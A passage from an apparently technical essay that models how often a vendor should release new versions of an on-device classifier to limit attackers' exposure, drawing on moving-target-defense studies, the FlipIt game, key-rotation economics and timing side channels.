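E = 1 − (1 − r)·(a − d) ÷ T

Each release therefore provides (1 − r)·(a − d) days of protection, or 2.6 days with these numbers, whether the next release comes a week or a month later. Delivering a day faster helps as much as delaying the attacker by a day. Releasing every three days instead of every four adds work but no protection, because exposure is already at its minimum.

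### When the delays vary

The formula assumes that a and d are fixed, that there is one attacker, and that r is constant. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and most of the corrections make frequent rotation look worse.

Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, studied a defender who keeps switching a computer system between configurations, and they let the attack time vary at random. If a configuration stays in place for τ days, the expected time during which an attacker controls it is

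E[max(τ − a, 0)]

where E[...] means the average over possible attack times. With a fixed attack time and no delivery lag, this is the same as T·E₀.

In their simulations, Li and Zheng drew attack times from an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. With an average of five days, 18% of attacks are ready within one day. When the exposure formula uses this distribution, with a one-day delivery lag, exposure rises from 0.35 to 0.60 under three-day releases and from 0.63 to 0.71 under weekly releases, but stays at 0.91 under monthly releases. Fast schedules therefore lose most of their apparent advantage if some attackers are quick.

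Having several attackers has a similar effect. If ten of them work independently, each with an exponential attack time averaging five days, the first one finishes after half a day on average. If that attacker sells or publishes the result, the vendor should set a to half a day, which is less than the one-day delivery lag.

Delivery lag also differs between devices, and using the average lag gives the wrong exposure. Suppose half of the devices update after one day and half after eight. With weekly releases and a fixed attack-ready delay of five days, the fast half has an exposure of 0.63 and the slow half an exposure of 1, for an average of 0.81. Putting the average lag of 4.5 days into the formula gives 0.95. An eight-day lag may be realistic, since the Chrome release on Android that Rula and colleagues followed took eight days to reach half of its devices.

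### When the transfer rate changes

A shorter interval probably raises r, because successive versions differ less. If r were 0.80 for versions three days apart, exposure under three-day releases would be 0.80, which is higher than under weekly releases with an r of 0.35.

An attacker who keeps every old version raises r further. In Ding and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10 images, compound transfer was 7% with one old version, 35% with three and 75% with seven, even though they had trained the versions to have different weaknesses. Suppose those figures hold for two vendors, one releasing every three days and the other every week, with a = 5 and d = 1. The faster vendor does much better at first, with an exposure of 0.07 on its second version against 0.47 on the weekly vendor's second. By day 21 the faster vendor is more exposed, with 0.75 on its eighth version against 0.63 on the weekly vendor's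 fourth.

The weekly vendor's advantage is temporary, since its own eighth version would have an exposure of 0.86.

### What an interval is worth

With fixed delays, every release adds the same 2.6 days of protection, so a vendor should release at the four-day limit if that protection is worth the cost of a release, and otherwise should not rotate for security at all. When attack times vary, each release adds less protection if releases are very frequent. With the exponential distribution, a release adds 1.2 days on a three-day schedule, 2.0 days on a weekly one and 2.7 days on a monthly one.

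Suppose a routine release costs $3,000, for the 60 hours of work assumed earlier at $50 an hour. If attacks would cause $3,000 of losses a day with every device exposed, the cheapest interval between releases is between six and seven days. At $30,000 a day, it is about a day and a half, provided r stays at 0.35 when releases are that frequent, which is doubtful. Below about $1,100 a day, rotation costs more than it saves. Users bear most of the losses, so a vendor that counts only its own losses will rotate less often than its users would want.

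Releases also differ in how much they delay the attacker. If new preprocessing raised the attack-ready delay from 5 days to 15, that release would gain the vendor 9.1 days instead of 2.6, so it could wait longer before the next one. Li and Zheng let the defender set a different interval for each configuration, which worked better in their simulations than using one interval for all of them. Their method also chose the next configuration more carefully than the simpler strategies did, so the gain didn't come from timing alone.

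### FlipIt, the game of stealthy takeover

Game theory offers another way to think about the interval. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, describe a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for a resource, such as a password or a computer. Either player can move at any time and pays a fixed cost for each move. A move gives that player control of the resource until the other one moves. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's benefit is

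share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time)

The cost is measured in time. In their example, each move costs as much as one second of control is worth.

Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. If the defender moves every 10 days and the attacker every 20, the attacker moves in half of the defender's intervals, on average halfway through. The attacker therefore has control a quarter of the time. If the attacker moves every 5 days instead, the defender has control only a quarter of the time. In general, the slower player's share of the time is the faster player's interval divided by twice the slower player's interval.

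When each player chooses the best interval in response to the other's, the player with the higher move cost ends up with a benefit of zero. The other player's benefit is 1 minus the ratio of the lower cost to the higher one. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender should work on lowering its move cost before moving often.

A defender who moves often enough can make the attacker give up. If the attacker can't see the defender's moves, the defender's interval must be shorter than twice the attacker's cost per move, so that the average attack isn't worthwhile. An attacker who can see each move does better by attacking immediately afterward, so the interval must be shorter than the attacker's cost per move. With any longer regular interval, this attacker has control almost all the time.

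Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, calculated how often a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys should replace them. They assumed that stealing all the keys costs an attacker $10,000 and that each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, or $40,000 a year for all of them. If the company replaces its keys more often than every three months, the attacker earns less than $10,000 between replacements and has no reason to attack. Replacing the keys costs about $4 per key per year, compared with an assumed loss of $200 a year for each stolen key.

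### How a classifier differs from a key

The key example depends on the attacker paying the full $10,000 after every replacement. A classifier's attacker usually pays much less after the first version. In the invented example of the attacker's hours, attacking a version with only new weights took 2% of the original work. If the same discount applied to the keys, each new attack would cost $200, and the company would have to replace the keys every 44 hours to make the attacker quit. If new preprocessing forced the attacker to redo 34% of the work, monthly replacement would be enough.

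A new key is also unrelated to the old one, while a new classifier shares weaknesses with its predecessor. A defender's move in the game always restores full control, but replacing a classifier restores at most a fraction 1 − r of it.

The game also assumes that one player controls the whole resource at any time. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to attackers with insider help, keeps this assumption. But a vendor's devices run several versions of the classifier at once, so an attack can work on some devices and not on others.

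An attack on a classifier takes time, which helps the vendor, whereas a move in FlipIt takes effect immediately. If a and d are both zero, the exposure formula gives E₀ = 1, which matches the FlipIt result for an attacker who sees every move and responds at once. The vendor's protection comes entirely from the days attackers spend building the attack after each release. Against a faster opponent, a vendor should first try to lengthen that delay or shorten delivery before it releases more often.

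The secrecy in FlipIt also becomes one-sided. Anyone with the app can see when a new model arrives, but the vendor can't see when someone has finished an attack on it. Van Dijk and colleagues describe the same situation for decryption keys, where an attacker can easily notice a key change but the owner may never notice a theft.

### Fixed and random schedules

Fixed intervals do best against an attacker who learns nothing about when the defender moves. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if neither player's intervals depend on what has happened in the game, regular moves with a random start beat random intervals with the same average.

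The advantage disappears when the attacker can find out when the defender last moved. Bowers and colleagues apply this to companies that make employees change passwords every 90 days. An attacker who knows the schedule can steal each new password as soon as it takes effect, so the employee almost never controls the account. They recommend changing passwords at random intervals instead.

In simulations by Van Dijk and colleagues, waiting a fixed time plus a random time after each move increased the defender's benefit by 15 to 140% compared with fully random intervals.

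Random timing is less useful for a classifier on users' devices, because the attacker can wait for each release before starting work. It can also increase exposure. Suppose a = 5, d = 1, and a vendor alternates between intervals of 2 and 12 days, which average a week. The current version is free of attacks for 2 days in the short interval, when the next version replaces it, and for 4 days in the long one, a total of 6 of every 14 days. Weekly releases would give 8 of 14. Alternating the intervals raises exposure from 0.63 to 0.72.

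Randomness can still discourage an attacker from investing in a new attack. With a fixed weekly schedule, a scammer who finishes on day 5 knows that the attack will work for three more days on a device that updates one day after each release. With a random schedule, it might work for a few hours or two weeks. Waiting at least a − d days and then adding a random delay would preserve this uncertainty without wasting releases. This schedule is similar to the one that did best in the FlipIt simulations.

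### Dwell time and schedules that attackers can see

The time for which a configuration stays active is its dwell time. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, study how much an attacker can learn during it. Their attacker sends requests to a cloud service that rotates among known configurations and tries to identify the active one from its response times. Averaging n measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √n. If the attacker sends m requests per second and the dwell time is Δ seconds, the smallest difference that the attacker can detect is roughly

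σ ÷ √(m·Δ)

where σ is the noise in one measurement. Cutting the dwell time to a quarter therefore only doubles the difference that an attacker can detect.

In one test, a service rotated among four versions of Python. One version was at least 0.3 milliseconds slower than each of the others, which was enough to identify it after 500 measurements. At one request per second, those measurements would take just over eight minutes, so rotating every hour wouldn't hide the slow version. Another test used 27 combinations of web server, Python version and database, but an attacker able to detect differences of 1.9 milliseconds could narrow them down to nine.

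Sengupta and Chowdhary point out that even if configurations look identical, an attacker who knows a fixed rotation order and its starting time can work out which one is active. They recommend random switching as a complement. They studied cloud services, not classifiers, and didn't test an attacker who times requests around each switch.

When a classifier runs on a server, the time each version stays in service limits how many test inputs an attacker can send to it. Lowd and Meek's attacker needed about 3,000 test messages to find a short list of words that got spam past a filter. An attacker who could send 100 a day unnoticed would need a month, and replacing the filter weekly would interrupt the search after 700 messages. The results from the old filter would still give the attacker a useful start on the new one.

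When a classifier runs on a phone, an attacker can test it without limit and can tell from the files which version is running. Dwell time therefore limits how long they can use an attack but hardly limits what they can learn.

### Releasing after an event

A vendor can also release a new version only after a sign of trouble, such as a published bypass or a jump in user reports. This uses fewer releases when attackers are slow and responds sooner when they are quick. Suppose attack times are exponentially distributed with an average of five days, and the vendor always releases a replacement three days after the first working attack appears. Releases then come every eight days on average, and with d = 1 and r = 0.35, exposure is 0.67. With a fixed eight-day schedule, releases are equally frequent, but exposure is 0.73.

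The result depends on the vendor noticing the attack and responding quickly. If the vendor takes 30 days to respond instead of three, exposure rises to 0.92, which is worse than under a fixed weekly schedule. If nobody reports the attack, the vendor never replaces the classifier. A sensible policy is to replace the classifier after a reported attack, or when it reaches a set maximum age, whichever comes first.

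Detection can also allow a longer maximum interval between replacements. In Bowers and colleagues' example of key rotation, moving the keys to a cloud provider that had a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing each theft lengthened the necessary interval from 3 months to 248 days. Stealing more keys increased the risk that the provider would notice, which made the attack less profitable. A classifier vendor's best chance of detection comes later, from the malicious files or pages that the attacker sends out.

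Attackers can learn from an event-triggered release that the vendor has noticed them. They can also provoke these releases, for instance by using a weaker attack to make the vendor replace a version while they save a better one. Mixing triggered and scheduled releases makes it harder for attackers to tell which kind a given release is. *QFlip* (2019), which trains a player to adapt its moves during the game, notes that the original FlipIt work left open how to design adaptive strategies in general.

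### What to measure before choosing an interval

The attack-ready delay matters most and is the hardest to measure. A vendor can estimate it by having its own testers attack one version, then releasing another and timing how long they take to attack that one. The testers need this practice because real attackers will have attacked earlier versions too. The fastest result is more useful than the average if attackers are likely to share their work. With weekly releases and a one-day lag, a drop in the attack-ready delay from five days to two raises exposure from 0.63 to 0.91.

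Delivery lag is easier to measure, because devices can report which model they run. The vendor needs the full distribution of lags, especially the share of devices that update before an attack is ready. If that share is small, the vendor should speed up delivery before releasing models more often.

A vendor has to measure the transfer rate at the release intervals it is considering. To choose between weekly and monthly releases, it could train versions a week apart and a month apart, build attacks on all the older versions together, and count how many also work on the next one. About 1,000 attacks that succeed on the older versions are enough to measure a rate of 35% to within three percentage points, if the attacks are independent. The test should allow input changes as large as real attackers can make, because attacks limited to small changes transfer poorly and would make frequent rotation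 look better than it is.

The vendor also needs to know how long it usually takes to discover an attack and how long it takes to test a release for false alarms. If testing takes ten days, the vendor can still release weekly by preparing versions in parallel, but each version is ten days out of date when it ships. All of these figures need regular updating because better reverse-engineering tools can shorten the attack-ready delay even if the vendor changes nothing.
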